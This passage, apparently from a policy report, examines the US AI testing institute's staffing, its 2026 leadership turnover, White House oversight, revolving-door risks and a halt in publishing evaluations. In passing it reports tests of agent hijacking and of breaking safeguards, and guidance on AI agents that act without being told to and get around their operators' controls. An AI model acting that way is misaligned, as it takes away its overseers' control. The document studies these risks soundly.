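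The institute's published work also suggests that it kept its ability to test models. At the end of September 2025 it released an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American models on 19 benchmarks. The evaluation covered performance, cost and security, including how easily an attacker could hijack an AI agent built on each model. This work required experienced engineers. But DeepSeek's models have downloadable weights, so the evaluation doesn't show how much access the institute still had to unreleased American models.

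By July 2026 the institute had "quietly become a key hub" for assessing threats from AI systems, according to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site. This suggests that it had not lost its technical staff a year earlier.

The losses did more damage to the institute's dealings with outsiders. Reich had worked with civil society groups and helped launch an international network of AI safety institutes, which began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten government members. Kelly had negotiated with the companies, and Stosz had led policy. The institute also lost Tabassi. She had spent more than 25 years in the civil service and was the lead author of NIST's widely used framework for managing AI risks, so she could help the newcomers and NIST's measurement scientists understand each other, which would have been useful after the objections to Christiano's appointment.

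### The case for keeping the institute

The institute's defenders in 2025 disagreed on many other issues. Ball, a critic of Biden's AI policy who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, wanted the government to keep the institute and give it more money.

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that he saw no reason to destroy the institute's work because of the label "AI safety". Many people in Washington wrongly believed that the institute worked to make AI "woke" or to censor it. Ball blamed the Biden administration for this, because it had used "AI safety" to cover everything from biased algorithms and misinformation to human extinction. As far as he knew, the institute had never published a document he would call woke. Its staff mostly worried about catastrophic risks, and he thought its parent agency, NIST, was the one preoccupied with bias and misinformation. Critics in 2024 had complained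 that Christiano's ties to effective altruism would turn the institute's attention away from bias, but a year later its narrow focus on catastrophic risks helped make it acceptable to the right.

Ball mainly argued that the government needed its own experts because the dangers were close. OpenAI had just reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stricter safeguards. Ball wrote that anyone who called such risks science fiction had to explain why both companies were wrong or lying.

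That argument isn't quite conclusive, since a company can gain from describing its product as dangerously powerful. But if companies might be exaggerating, the government has more reason to employ people who can check their claims.

He also argued that closing the institute would be wasteful because the administration would have to build the same capability somewhere else. The institute already had skilled staff and testing agreements, and it had no regulatory powers for conservatives to fear. Jim Secreto, Raimondo's former deputy chief of staff, was from the other party but made much the same point. He told Axios that even if Trump and Lutnick wanted a different policy, they would be "best served" by keeping the nonpartisan technical staff who could carry it out. An unnamed former Commerce official thought Lutnick would be giving up influence, because the institute gave him "a seat at the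 table".

Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the planned cuts "a gift to China". Meyer reported that Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the cuts would save a trivial amount and do immense harm to national security. He was clearly right about the savings, because the institute has never had a large budget. Reich described its original funding as "couch change" from elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

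Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that closing the institute would not make American companies more competitive, because the whole industry needed somebody to coordinate work on standards. Ball developed a similar idea with the example of a hospital that wants an AI system to update its health records. Neither the hospital's technology chief nor the state regulator knows how to tell whether the system is reliable enough, so the regulator asks for long reports instead. The institute could publish tools for building tests of real tasks, which would let the hospital measure the system and the regulator write a rule with a numerical requirement.

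One reader of Ball's essay objected that a small office does better with a narrow job. He proposed that existing regulators pay for tests in their own industries, except those critical to national security. This seems right, because a team of a few dozen could hardly test whether frontier models help with bioweapons and also supply hospitals with evaluations. Ball himself accepted that the institute could not write tests for the whole economy.

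It is hard to know whether any of this influenced the administration. Carson, Green-Lowe, Givens and Secreto all spoke before NIST settled on 73 dismissals, while Ball's essay came out afterwards. But the institute survived in roughly the form that Ball and Secreto recommended, with new priorities and most of the old technical staff. By then, few people still defended the word "safety", even among those who wanted to keep the work. Obernolte had said in early February that he would reintroduce a bill in Congress to rename the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability.

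### What would have reduced the losses

No retention policy would have kept Kelly for long, but the department could have prepared for her departure. In the three months between the election and her exit, Raimondo's team could have chosen a career civil servant as deputy director and fully involved that person in the dealings with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute would then have had an obvious acting head on 5 February, two weeks before the reports of mass dismissals. Tabassi would have been the natural choice for deputy, and the offer might have given her a reason to stay.

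NIST could also have told its technical staff sooner that they would keep their jobs. Twelve days passed between the first reports and the dismissals, during which the institute's evaluators had reason to respond to recruiters. NIST kept them anyway, so it would have lost nothing by promising this earlier. Officials may not have known on 19 February whom they would keep, but the White House soon asked agencies to list essential positions to exclude from the next round of cuts, and the institute's testing jobs were easy to justify as essential to national security.

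A different mix of appointments would have put fewer people at risk of losing their jobs. Permanent employees of NIST's own laboratories could have joined the institute on temporary assignments and kept their permanent status. They would have had little experience with frontier models at first, but the institute was already training people. Loans from universities offer similar protection, but they also make it easy to leave, as Reich and Russell did, so they suit advisers better than the engineers who maintain the tests.

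A law establishing the institute would have helped less than its supporters tend to assume, because it wouldn't have shortened employees' probation. The CHIPS offices were established by law and had billions of dollars in funding, yet they accounted for 42 of the 73 dismissals. A law could still have made the institute harder to abolish and given it its own budget, which would have been worth having.

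That risk has since grown, because new employees may now also need written certification to stay after their trial period. NIST could avoid losing good evaluators by accident if it named a deputy to handle the certifications and started each one a couple of months before it was due.

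## Choosing and replacing directors in 2026

The institute lost two directors in three months in 2026 and has had only an acting one since July. Collin Burns, an alignment researcher, lost the post within days in April, reportedly because the White House objected to his ties to Anthropic. Chris Fall, a science administrator, replaced him and resigned in July. Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then became the institute's acting director as well, and by November some of its officials were reportedly answering to the White House.

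### Collin Burns

Burns had the kind of experience that the institute struggles to hire. He had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, as a member of technical staff at Anthropic, according to the LinkedIn profile cited in MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Much of his research is about how people can supervise models that know more than they do. At Berkeley he helped develop a way to estimate whether a statement is true from a model's internal activity, without trusting its answers. At OpenAI he led experiments in which a weak model trained a stronger one, which often outperformed the weak model. He also helped write MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that developers used for years to compare their models.

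He left Anthropic for the government job. MeriTalk doesn't report whether he sold shares or gave up unvested ones, so the full cost to him is unknown.

The Washington Post, citing anonymous sources, reported that the White House had Burns removed after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. In MeriTalk's retelling, officials asked him to resign as director. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* says he lasted four days.

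The Commerce Department gave its version to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher to Direct Federal* (Mitchell, 2026) reported on 23 April that the department had "tapped" Burns but had chosen Fall while Burns was still being onboarded. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. A note at the end of the story corrects an earlier version, which had said Burns would leave CAISI. The correction brought the story closer to the department's position that he had never properly started.

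The two accounts could both be true, since Burns was four days into a federal job and may have been the director while still onboarding. The Associated Press later wrote simply that the government had hired and then fired him.

The accounts differ on the reason, but "a different direction" is not a reason and doesn't contradict the Post's explanation. A department official confirmed that Burns would not lead the institute, so the removal is documented. The reported Anthropic motive is unconfirmed but plausible, since the administration and the company were on bad terms.

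The Post's account of the White House discovering Burns's work at Anthropic is odd, because he listed the company on a public profile. The Commerce Department must have known where its new director had been working the month before. The most likely explanation is that the department chose him without getting the White House's agreement, or got it from someone who hadn't looked closely.

### The quarrel with Anthropic

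Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a supply chain risk to national security, an effective blacklisting that Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year as Trump’s China AI fight* dates to February 2026. By April the two sides were in court.

Burns was a researcher, and neither MeriTalk nor Mitchell suggests that he had any part in Anthropic's decision about military use. Mitchell also cites an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had released to only about 40 organizations because it was so good at hacking. Some of the government evidently thought Anthropic's technology was too useful to give up, even while the White House was reportedly turning away a former Anthropic employee.

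A more respectable argument against Burns was that OpenAI or Google might not want a director who had worked for a competitor a few weeks earlier. The director oversees the institute's agreements with developers and would see how their unreleased models performed. But nobody has reported that a rival developer complained or that the White House raised this concern.

### How far recusal would have gone

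Standard ethics rules covered Burns's main tie, which was to Anthropic. The one-year impartiality rule would have kept him out of specific matters involving the company unless the department authorized him to take part, and he would have had to sell any Anthropic shares or get a waiver. The one-year rule would not have applied to OpenAI, because he had left it by the end of 2024.

A former employee with no shares faces fewer restrictions than a sitting board member such as Christiano, who had to give up all model evaluations after he joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. Burns would have had no continuing interest in Anthropic's profits, so Google's competition with Anthropic would not alone have barred him from working on a test of Google's Gemini. He could have dealt with four of the five American developers known to have testing agreements with the institute.

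The fifth became very important in June, when, according to Straight Arrow, the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the company's strongest models. The department was worried about the models' hacking abilities, but lifted the controls about two weeks later. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, quotes Anthropic as saying that the institute's researchers had tested the company's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

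That was probably the institute's most consequential test of the summer, and Burns should not have supervised it. If he had stepped aside, a deputy would have had to handle it, perhaps under pressure from a White House that was fighting Anthropic. Critics could easily have attributed any result that favored the company to his involvement if he had taken part with the department's permission. Recusal would have made his appointment workable but left the institute without an active director during a crisis.

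### Chris Fall

Fall was a much safer choice politically and had no reported ties to a frontier developer. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the second half of Trump's first term. He had also held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research and worked on defense programs in the White House science office. Most recently, he had spent nearly four years as vice president for applied sciences at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technical research for the government. Nothing in MeriTalk's account of his career suggests that he had tested a frontier model himself.

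A Commerce Department spokesperson said Fall would bring "the scientific leadership needed" for America to lead the world in evaluating frontier models. That description is reasonable, since Fall has managed large research programs. A director doesn't have to run the tests personally, but does have to know whom to believe when the testers disagree.

During Fall's three months as director, the White House had begun to rely on the institute to determine which models were a real step up in dangerous abilities, Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. In May the Commerce Department deleted a web page about its testing agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and never explained why. The executive order on voluntary testing and the controls on Anthropic followed in June. It isn't publicly known how much of this was Fall's decision.

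The department confirmed Fall's resignation on Monday 20 July but told Johnson nothing about the circumstances. Three days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, a strong model with downloadable weights. The release revived an argument inside the administration about restricting Chinese models. The institute tests such models, but no source connects the argument to Fall's resignation.

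### Was the job always temporary?

After Fall resigned, a Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that his appointment "was always intended to be temporary" and that Raman had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. Raman had taken office only on 30 June, so he must have begun looking for a new director almost as soon as he arrived. That timing supports the official's claim, as does the speed of Fall's selection. The department needed someone at once when Burns's appointment fell through, and a former Trump official would have been an obvious stopgap.

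But the department didn't mention any of this in April, when it announced Fall as "the next Director", with no "acting" or "interim". An employer who wants a temporary head usually says so, partly so that good candidates know to apply. If the department had planned for his departure, it ought to have had a successor ready by July, but it told Axios that it expected to name one "in the coming weeks".

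The remark may be partly true. Fall could have agreed to stay for a while, perhaps until NIST had a confirmed director, and then left earlier than expected. But an official would also say this to make an abrupt resignation look planned. Without a document from April or Fall's own account, there is no good way to tell.

Counts of the turnover vary. MeriTalk's report calls Fall the second CAISI director to resign within three months, which assumes the Post's version of Burns's departure is correct. Straight Arrow reports that three testing chiefs left in about a year but names only Burns and Fall. If the third is Elizabeth Kelly, the departures span more than "about a year", because she left 17 months before Fall.

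### Arvind Raman as acting director

Raman is a mechanical engineer and former dean of engineering at Purdue University in Indiana. Trump nominated him to run NIST in October 2025, and the Senate confirmed him on 18 May 2026. ANSI's *Senate Confirms Arvind Raman as NIST Director* (2026) notes that this was his first federal job. After 20 days as director, he also became acting head of the institute.

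His background fits NIST better than it fits the institute. According to NIST (2026), he has researched atomic force microscopy, which maps surfaces at atomic scale with a tiny probe, as well as human biomechanics and electronics manufacturing. He had often worked with NIST researchers on nanotechnology. His years of distinguishing an instrument's errors from real features of a surface should help him ask good questions about an AI test. He would still need others to tell him whether an evaluator had given a model enough time and the right tools.

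The bigger problem is that Raman has limited time for the institute. NIST works on everything from quantum technology to manufacturing, and The Next Web points out that the arrangement gives one person two demanding jobs. Raman already oversaw the institute as NIST's director, so in practice it has lost the one person whose whole job was to run it.

The arrangement has lasted much longer than the department suggested it would. In early September, ANSI's *Movers and Shakers* (2026) reported that Raman was still leading both organizations. On 8 November, the Associated Press found that there was still no permanent director, almost 16 weeks after the department had promised one within weeks. As of 5 December 2026, no announcement of an appointment has come to light.

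Unlike a new director from outside, Raman, as acting head, already has Senate confirmation and direct access to the commerce secretary. He has no reported ties to a frontier developer, and he can lend the institute staff from NIST's laboratories without asking anyone else. But he is badly placed to recruit because he can't tell candidates who will be in charge next year.

### Reporting to the White House

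On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the institute to the White House. The story, which Reuters summarized, cited a White House official and a senior Commerce official but did not name the three. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

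According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier, around mid-April, to help manage the institute. This was close to the time when Burns arrived and left. Lutnick may have wanted to prevent another clash over a director, or he may have invited them before that clash and failed to prevent it. The report gives only a rough date, so both explanations are guesses.

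The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November, in a story carried by ABC News. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that officials at the institute had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The AP didn't identify the office or say how many people were involved. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the institute and instead described its new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that Trump had commissioned.

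These two reports support each other fairly well because they came from different outlets and appear to rely on different people, serving officials in one case and former officials in the other. That makes the new reporting line better supported than the story about resignation threats in 2024, which came from a single article. It is still unconfirmed, and the reports differ somewhat. The Information described a planned move of three people, while the Associated Press described a request to staff who might stay at the Commerce Department. The plan may have shrunk in the four weeks between the reports, or the informal arrangement may have been a first step toward it.

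Formally, the institute's staff answer to Raman, who answers to Lutnick. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), another copy of the Associated Press story, calls the institute "an independent division" of the Commerce Department. That overstates its independence, because no law protects it from the secretary or the president. An informal reporting line adds another boss without replacing the formal one. If testers found that a popular model could help someone attack a power grid, Raman would still decide what to do with the result, but the White House might hear about it first and have a view on what to do.

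Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might politicize decisions about threats such as bioweapons, or that the institute might soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said the hope was for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" to make policy that serves the public. Others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since an office with so small a budget could use the White House's support, and the White House would expect to be consulted in return.

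White House support for the institute isn't very stable, either. David Sacks, the White House's chief adviser on AI, left in March 2026, and The Next Web notes that it had not named a replacement. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of the month, and that Cairncross had clashed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. In October, Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The institute's next director could therefore have to satisfy Raman and Lutnick formally, Kratsios and Cairncross in practice, and Clayton when agencies disagree.

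### Burns and Christiano compared

The government has now had two disputed appointments of alignment researchers at the institute. The table sets out what is known about each.

| | Paul Christiano, 2024 | Collin Burns, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Post | Head of AI safety | Director |
| Who reportedly objected | NIST staff and scientists | The White House |
| Tie at issue | Effective altruism and longtermism | Recent job at Anthropic |
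| Channel | Anonymous complaints to VentureBeat before the announcement | A request to resign, which the Washington Post then reported |
| Official position | Confirmed the appointment, never addressed the reported threats | Confirmed the change of choice, gave no reason |
| Result | Took the post and was still advising the institute in September 2026 | Out after about four days |

Ethics rules cover former employers but not beliefs, so Burns's tie was easier to manage than Christiano's. Yet the government kept Christiano and dropped Burns, probably because of who objected to each. The NIST scientists who objected to Christiano could leak and threaten to leave but had no say in the decision, while the White House could end Burns's appointment.

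The press also played a different part in 2026. In 2024 the objectors needed publicity because they had no other power, and the department announced Christiano's appointment even though it had forty days to reconsider. In 2026 the objectors succeeded in private and the public learned about it afterwards, so Burns's supporters had no comparable period in which to defend him or propose a recusal.

Christiano had also been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust until he joined the government, and he was still working at the institute when the White House reportedly objected to Burns. The administration therefore doesn't seem to have applied a general ban on people with a past at Anthropic. It may have cared less about Christiano's tie because it was two years old, or because he attracted less attention as an adviser than a director would.

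Part of the difference comes from the rank of the two jobs. A director speaks for the institute, meets company executives and appears before Congress, so a president has a stronger claim to choose the director than to choose the head of testing. The timing deserves criticism, because if the White House was going to reject anyone from Anthropic, the department should have found out before Burns left his job.

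### An expert, an administrator or an acting head

A technical expert can tell when a test is too easy or a company's explanation doesn't make sense, and can persuade other experts to join. Almost everyone with that experience got it at a frontier developer or at a nonprofit that works closely with several of them. Hiring such a person as director means a year or so of recusals from the former employer's models, suspicion from its rivals, and the risk that the White House will reject the director for reasons unrelated to the work. Ruling out former Anthropic staff would avoid some of these problems today, but it would also exclude people from one of the largest employers of experienced safety researchers, and the next administration might be quarreling with a different company.

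An administrator such as Fall is easier to appoint and can deal with every developer from the first day. He may also be better at getting money and cooperation from other agencies, which the institute badly needs. But he has to rely on his senior technical staff, and a small office may have only one or two people who can challenge the others' conclusions. Christiano's withdrawal from all model evaluations in September weakened this internal check. A lack of ties to developers also doesn't guarantee a long tenure, since Fall stayed only about three months.

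An acting head causes few problems at first, which is why such arrangements tend to last a long time. Raman can sign documents and maintain the agreements with developers, but he has less reason to start a two-year research program or reorganize teams that a successor may want to arrange differently. Meanwhile, other parts of the government have an opening to make the smaller decisions. The vacancy may have made it easier for the White House to draw in the institute's senior staff, although the White House official gave poor coordination as the reason.

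The best compromise is probably an administrator as director with a strong technical deputy. The deputy could come from an AI developer, publish a list of recusals on the first day and hand any test of the former employer's models to a named colleague. Christiano's case suggests that an expert with awkward ties can keep a post below director even through a change of president, though that is only one case. The arrangement would fail if the director ignored the deputy, or if the White House decided to require its approval for deputies too.

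Whichever kind of director it prefers, the Commerce Department should settle objections before the candidate resigns from any position. It could send the White House a one-page summary of the candidate's employers, shares and proposed recusals, and wait for a written answer, which might take a week. A researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI who gets a call from the department now will remember what happened to Burns, and would be sensible to ask for that written answer before resigning.

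A law might eventually help. Representative Jay Obernolte wants to make the institute a permanent unit of NIST, and Congress could also give its director a fixed term or require a reason for removal. Making the institute permanent would not by itself provide either protection. NIST is permanent, yet it had no confirmed director from the start of 2025 until Raman took office.

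## Judging what the movement does to independent testing

People who move between the institute, AI companies and safety nonprofits can make the institute's tests better or worse. They may bring skills that the government lacks. They may also bring one group's assumptions about which risks matter, be lenient with companies that might hire them, or take knowledge with them when they leave. Outsiders should be able to find some evidence of each effect in the institute's work, even though they can't know people's motives.

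| Possible effect | Sign to look for |
|---|---|
| Skills carried into government | Developers and other testers use or credit the institute's findings |
| Shared assumptions about risk | Tests follow the interests of the staff's former employers and skip other risks on the official task list |
| Softness towards likely employers | Companies that hire testers get gentler tests than companies that don't |
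| Lost knowledge | After people leave, testing stops or new scores can't be compared with old ones |

### Softness in other fields

Economists have mostly studied softness, because it is the easiest of the four to count. The clearest evidence comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners often leave for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiner who decided each one, the firm that filed it, and any firm that later hired the examiner. Examiners granted 12.6 to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who approved 60 of every 100 applications from other firms would approve about 68 to 71 from a future employer.

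Those firms probably didn't just file better applications, because the office assigns applications within a specialty more or less at random, and the patents that examiners granted to their future employers were worse, receiving 21 to 27% fewer citations. Examiners were also lenient towards firms they might have hoped to join. Grant rates were 6.2 to 11% higher for firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer, and the leniency was greatest in years when firms were hiring.

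Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, seem to behave differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 SEC lawyers through 284 civil accounting cases from 1990 to 2007. About 31% of the lawyers left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the case led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyer charged the chief executive personally.

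SEC lawyers who later joined firms that specialize in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Moving from the 50th to the 75th percentile of specialization was associated with 28% higher damages and a 7.4% greater likelihood of charging the chief executive. This is probably because the firms wanted people who knew how to build a case, and lawyers could show that with an aggressive record. But some outcomes were weaker when future specialists worked in Washington or joined firms with many former SEC staff.

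The SEC study also found, in a smaller sample, that lawyers who had come from private firms were neither tougher nor softer than the rest. This matters for appointments like those of Christiano and Burns.

Credit rating analysts fall somewhere in between. In *Revolving doors on Wall Street*, Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia (2016) compared their ratings with those of benchmark agencies. Analysts inflated their ratings of future employers before changing jobs, but showed no sign of doing so for other companies they rated. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Elisabeth Kempf found that analysts who left for investment banks were more accurate than their peers, according to ProMarket, an economics publication.

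### Why the studies disagree, and which one fits AI testing

The studies disagree less than they appear to, because they measured different things. The patent and credit rating studies measured how people treated the firm that later hired them. The SEC study measured how tough lawyers were on average across all defendants. A lawyer could be hard on twenty companies and gentle with one, and still look tough in the data. The SEC study also had no data on investigations that ended without charges, where a favor would be easiest to hide.

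The jobs differ too. A future employer can see an SEC lawyer's results in court records. A patent examiner works with little supervision, and Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the supervisor's approval as mostly a "rubber stamp".

AI testing has much in common with patent examination. Testers earn far less than the companies could pay them, there are only a few likely employers, and everyone knows whose model is being tested. Testers also have a lot of discretion over how hard they try. If an evaluator spends two days trying to get dangerous help from a model, when ten days would have succeeded, the reassuring result looks the same as one from an honest test.

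On the other hand, developers hire evaluators partly to find faults. An evaluator who breaks a company's safeguards gives it a strong reason to hire them, much as an SEC lawyer does by winning large damages. But this incentive exists only if people outside the institute can learn who found what. Publishing the institute's results therefore probably makes AI testing more like SEC enforcement and less like the patent office.

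Nobody can repeat Tabakovic and Wollmann's patent study at the institute because there is too little data. The study used a million decisions, while the institute has published a handful of model evaluations and doesn't name the staff who ran them. Only Kelly and Christiano are publicly known to have later taken jobs at a developer or the foundation that controls one. For now, outsiders have to judge the tests' independence by examining the tests themselves.

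### Which risks the institute tests

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is the most detailed recent example. Its 21 pages cover the Chinese model's general ability in software, science and mathematics, its hacking ability, how easily an attacker can hijack an agent built on it, and whether it refuses dangerous requests about hacking and biology.

This selection follows the official task list more closely than the interests of the safety nonprofits. The GLM-5.2 report has no test for self-copying, an early interest of ARC's evaluators, and none for whether the model deceives its users. If former nonprofit staff had been steering the institute towards their own concerns, one would expect the report to include those tests. The report also leaves out chemical weapons, though they are on the task list.

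Alignment researchers' concerns appear in the institute's guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) deals with AI agents that take significant actions without being told to, and so get around their operators' controls. Christiano and his colleagues had worried about this for years, but by October 2026 it was hardly a niche concern. Agents escaping control had been in the news for months, and two security agencies wrote the guidance jointly with the institute.

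The biology test in the GLM-5.2 report could exaggerate a model's danger because it measures whether the model answers sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers are correct. A model that confidently gives useless instructions would look more dangerous than one that refuses. The report states this limitation, so readers can allow for it.

Regulators can also absorb assumptions from the people they deal with at work, not only from former employers. Another ProMarket article points out that SEC lawyers deal constantly with defense lawyers and almost never with the lawyers who bring private suits, so they may pick up the defense side's hostility to those suits. The institute's evaluators are in a similar position because they need developers' cooperation to do their work and have much less reason to talk to, say, a job applicant rejected by biased software.

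### Whether its methods match METR's

The institute and METR both relate a task's difficulty to a model's chance of completing it, but they measure difficulty differently. METR's best-known measure uses the time a skilled person needs for the task. The institute uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models solved which tasks. On the institute's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of success by ten, which would raise a 50% chance to about 91%.

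The institute also ran some tests with Inspect, software from UK AISI, and built others itself, including a private test of translating programs into other languages and another of hijacking. The overlap with METR is about what one would expect from two groups working on the same problem, so it is not evidence that the institute simply imported METR's program. Even a close match could mean only that METR's methods were good.

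### How it treats different developers

The institute tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 fairly. It used the company's recommended settings, including a custom prompt for the mathematics problems, without which the scores were 5 to 10% lower. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's own benchmark results to check that it was running the model properly. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but the institute found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that the model could not have seen in training. The institute also reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks had worked on GLM-5.2, a finding in favor of a Chinese model even though the institute's tasks include finding weaknesses in rivals' systems.

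Softness towards American companies is much harder to check. The American models in the report's table of ability scores all come from Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the most likely future employers, and neither company is consistently ahead. Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2% on a test of writing working attacks on browser software, against 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while GPT-5.5 scored higher on a set of hacking puzzles, 70.5% to 65.6%. Both did far better than GLM-5.2. But a high score on a dangerous ability doesn't favor the developer, so these comparisons provide little evidence about softness.

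Reports that criticize an American model's safeguards before release would be more useful evidence. In NIST's list of the institute's publications, the last test of an unreleased model before the 2026 halt is a joint one with UK AISI from late 2024. The evaluations listed since then are of Chinese models, made by companies that few of the institute's staff are likely to join. The institute's toughest public findings are therefore about the companies it has least reason to please. This pattern is consistent with leniency toward American companies, but also with the institute's orders to study foreign systems and the fact that anyone can test a model with downloadable weights.

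OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support, according to ABC News. That could mean the company respects the testers, or that it finds them undemanding.

### The halt in publication

In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly ordered the institute to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) attributes this to a story that cited several people familiar with the matter. No public order has come to light.

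The institute has continued to publish some work, so the Associated Press's statement in November that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The GLM-5.2 assessment came out on 17 July, more than a month after the reported order, and included scores for American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) followed a week later. NIST's list also includes the October and November guidance and an item on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The order may have covered only reports about American models, or officials may have relaxed it for Chinese ones.

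Some results on Chinese models disappeared. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told the institute to study whether these models repeat Communist Party talking points and to publish what it found "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 report has no section on these talking points, and the Kimi K3 report covers only hacking.

Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June asking that the institute be free to publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid insecure models.

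Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick on 13 August. He asked why the White House had removed Burns and Fall, why the web page on testing agreements had disappeared, and why the institute couldn't publish its assessments. He also asked whether the institute would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and how the department would measure their risks without a permanent director. He wanted answers by 1 September, but no reply is publicly known. His claim that the White House removed Fall is doubtful, since the department says Fall resigned.

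Staffing is a poor explanation for the halt. The order reportedly came from above the staff, and no report says that they asked for it, though evaluators who hoped to work for OpenAI might be glad not to publish bad news about it. The institute could also still write reports, as its work in July showed.

Secrecy is a better explanation for the halt, which was reported a week after Trump's June order on classified hacking tests. The order also let the director of the National Security Agency decide when to share the results. Budd drew the same connection. A detailed account of which model is best at breaking into computers could help an attacker choose one. But secrecy doesn't easily explain why the institute published just such a comparison in July, or why the results on censorship, which would be no use to a hacker, are missing.

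Political control fits the wider pattern better. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to produce key documents about its testing framework, despite an agreement it had made after a freedom of information lawsuit. The Pentagon has also scrapped public reports on its weapons tests, according to the headline of Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). AI safety researchers had nothing to do with that decision. Officials at the institute now reportedly answer to the White House as well, so the institute may not decide what it publishes.

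Whatever the reason, the halt makes lenient evaluations more likely and harder to detect, because timid evaluators no longer have to worry about outsiders checking their work. It also prevents honest evaluators from showing that their work is good.

### What the British institute gets for more money

UK AISI is a useful comparison because it hires from the same companies and nonprofits. The Associated Press puts its budget at about eight times the US institute's $10 million. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says almost six times, because it counts the US institute's funding this year as about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. IFP, a think tank, estimates that the US institute would need at least $84 million a year, roughly what Britain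 already spends, to do all the work the AI Action Plan assigns it to prepare the country for AI.

UK AISI also has more than three times the staff, and its skills are easier to see from outside. According to Transformer, OpenAI's published account of GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's of Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the American institute found. This doesn't mean the American testers are worse, since Transformer calls them some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and Anthropic has said that they tested its safeguards. Transformer's praise deserves some caution because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, but anyone can check its count of vulnerabilities against the companies' published accounts.

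Geoffrey Irving's career shows how the British office gains and loses such people. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before he joined UK AISI in April 2024, the month Christiano's appointment became public. His main reasons, given in *Why I joined AISI*, were that safety research was moving too slowly compared with AI itself and that technical work close to policy had even fewer senior people than the companies' safety teams did. He first worked on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, and became chief scientist.

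In *Reflections on AISI*, his 2026 account of leaving, Irving writes that he arrived thinking most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. After two years he called that "a bad take" and blamed the narrow range of approaches that companies' safety teams pursue partly on "a dose of groupthink". This is one person's account of himself, but it shows that people don't necessarily keep the views of their last employer.

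Irving left for family reasons, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit for alignment research. He planned to keep advising UK AISI, much as Christiano advised the American institute while running ARC, and British officials will have to ask the same questions about that arrangement. No figures on UK AISI's turnover have come to light, so his departure can't show whether Britain keeps its researchers longer, though a larger staff does make the loss of one researcher easier to absorb.

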